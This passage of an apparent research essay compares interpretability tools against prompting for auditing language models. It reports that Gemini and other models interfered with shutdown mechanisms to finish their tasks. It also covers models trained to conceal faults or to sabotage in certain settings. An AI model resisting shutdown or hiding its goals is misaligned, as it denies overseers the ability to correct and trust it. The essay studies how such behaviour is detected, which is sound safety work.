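This gap would probably affect attribution graphs more than it affects lists of features. An expert can choose a promising token, doubt a label such as "medication safety deflection" until an intervention confirms it, and recognise when error nodes make a graph uninformative. An agent would need to make the same judgements or have software that made them. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoder and the oracles in several stages before their agent could use it. They developed these stages by testing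 on 12 models set aside for the purpose. They think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

All of these comparisons used behaviours that researchers had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied odd behaviours that turned up when they ran models mostly on real users' prompts. For each one, an AI investigator edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour appeared in new replies.

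In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the highest number it could return. With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, the function returned numbers from 2 to 11, whereas Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the names had caused most of the errors.

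The researchers used these experiments to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Opus 4.8 could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, but none of these improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

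The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It still held after another Claude model tried overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools. The predictor could choose which parts of the conversation to examine, so generic prompts can't explain the failure as they might in *AuditBench*.

The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were often already visible in the conversation. The tools almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's text included a causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

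This matters for developers' case reports because Anthropic uses the same kinds of tools in its system cards. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours in those reports tend to be more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may be easier to detect in a model's activations. But they conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs should count only as suggestive evidence. They also point out that most of the reports don't separate what investigators learned from the tool from what they could have learned by reading the transcript.

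### What the missing comparison leaves unknown

An attribution graph is meant to supply the causal links that these tools left out. A graph of Gemma's wrong number might have shown features for "max" and "min" contributing to it, which would have suggested that renaming the inputs would help. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions, since an agent that could intervene might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. A graph might have been allowed, because investigators can build one from the original run without changing the prompt, but the agent couldn't have intervened to test the links it showed.

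There is also reason to expect little or no gain from attribution graphs. On the altered Haiku model, the generic sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none turned up for reward-model biases in general. A transcoder trained on the same text might well have the same gap, so its graph could trace the chocolate habit without revealing the goal. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by including the invented documents in their transcoder's training text.

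The poor results for sparse autoencoders and the success of natural language autoencoders therefore don't establish whether graphs would work. Nobody has measured how many more hidden behaviours an auditor would find with graphs, how often the graphs would mislead the auditor, or whether the same hours would be better spent on prompts.

### A puzzle settled by rewording the prompt

Some questions about a model's motives don't require internal tools. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a task, which could look like self-preservation. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a less worrying explanation, that the model was trying to finish its task and the instructions hadn't made clear that shutdown came first.

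Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports on an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to state explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished.

This is strong evidence against an overriding drive to survive, because such a drive should have persisted when the instruction became clearer. It doesn't rule out a weaker motive, where the model avoids shutdown in order to finish its task, but only when no clear instruction forbids it. That would still concern a developer, since real instructions are often unclear.

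Rewording was less effective on other models. Palisade tried several versions of the instruction, including one that said allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often didn't eliminate it.

Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Unclear wording doesn't easily explain this difference. Palisade's researchers also describe the models as trying to complete their tasks, but it remains unclear why this sometimes outweighs a clear instruction. An attribution graph might help explain why if it accounted for attention,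 since the model has to bring information from the instruction to the point where it decides what to do.

### Whether to try simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which investigators try simple methods first and judge tools by their results on tasks. In the shutdown study, for example, investigators answered most of the question about Gemini by reading its reasoning and changing a few sentences. An attribution graph would have been a slow way to reach the same answer.

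The opposing argument is that simple methods work only while a model's reasons show in what it writes or does. A model that successfully conceals a goal, or that never puts its reasoning into words, could pass every behavioural test that auditors think of. Mechanistic tools take time to build and investigators need practice with them, so on this view developers should start work before such a model appears and continue even if the tools do poorly on a current benchmark.

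Most of the evidence from existing audits favours simple methods. Prompting did best in *AuditBench* and on the secret-keeping models, and Anthropic found the immediate causes of its hacking incidents mainly by editing transcripts. The strongest evidence against this pattern is that agents auditing the Haiku model without access to training data rarely found the root cause unless they had a natural language autoencoder.

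The most relevant results for the disagreement come from the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which had learned from examples and received stronger training to conceal their behaviour. Prompting lost most of its advantage on these models, as the second argument predicts, but the internal tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Better concealment therefore increased the need for internal tools, but the existing ones did not help.

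The findings on everyday behaviours are a further warning. If a tool doesn't help explain a simple coding mistake, where researchers can check the answer, they have less reason to trust it on a hidden motive that they can't check. The tools might still work better on deliberate concealment, but their developers need to show this.

Auditors who have to assess a model now have good reason to start with simple methods. That doesn't settle how much developers should invest in tracing, because a benchmark whose secrets can be revealed by prompting can't measure how useful a tool is for finding secrets that prompting misses.

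### A fair test of tracing

A fair test would have blinded investigators audit the same models for the same number of hours, some with attribution graphs and some without. Three groups would be more informative than two.

| Group | Prompts and edited transcripts | Active features and steering | Edges between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes | No | No |
| Feature search | Yes | Yes | No |
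| Tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two groups would use features from the same transcoder, so any difference between them would come from the edges. Without the feature-search group, the organisers could conclude that tracing helped when the benefit came from steering or from a good list of features.

The models should vary in how they learned their faults and how well they hide them. Some should have no planted fault, so that the organisers can count false alarms. Others should misbehave only in certain settings, like the models Anthropic trained to commit sabotage when used inside the company but generally not elsewhere. These would test whether graphs help when auditors aren't given the right reply to trace.

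Investigators differ in skill, so each should audit several models, switching tools between models and never auditing the same one twice. They would need training before using attribution graphs. The organisers should report the time and resources spent on training investigators and building the transcoders separately from the hours spent on each audit.

Finding a fault and explaining it need separate scores. After the blind stage, the organisers could tell all the groups what each model does wrong and ask them to predict the results of prompt edits and interventions that no group has seen. Some of these changes should have no effect, so that investigators can't score well by predicting that every change has one. If tracing didn't help investigators find faults but did improve their predictions, that would support using it only after another method had found the problem.

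A test with people would have to be large unless graphs made a big difference. Suppose the feature-search group finds the fault in 35% of audits. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, would require about 170 audits in each group. For a rise to 75%, about 20 would be enough. At 40 hours per audit, three groups of 20 audits would take 2,400 hours.

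AI agents could run far more audits than people could. The *AuditBench* schedule included 896 audits per tool, though repeated audits of the same model are not fully independent. Because of the tool-to-agent gap, if agents did not benefit from graphs, that would be only weak evidence that experts would not either, so the organisers would still need at least a small trial with people.
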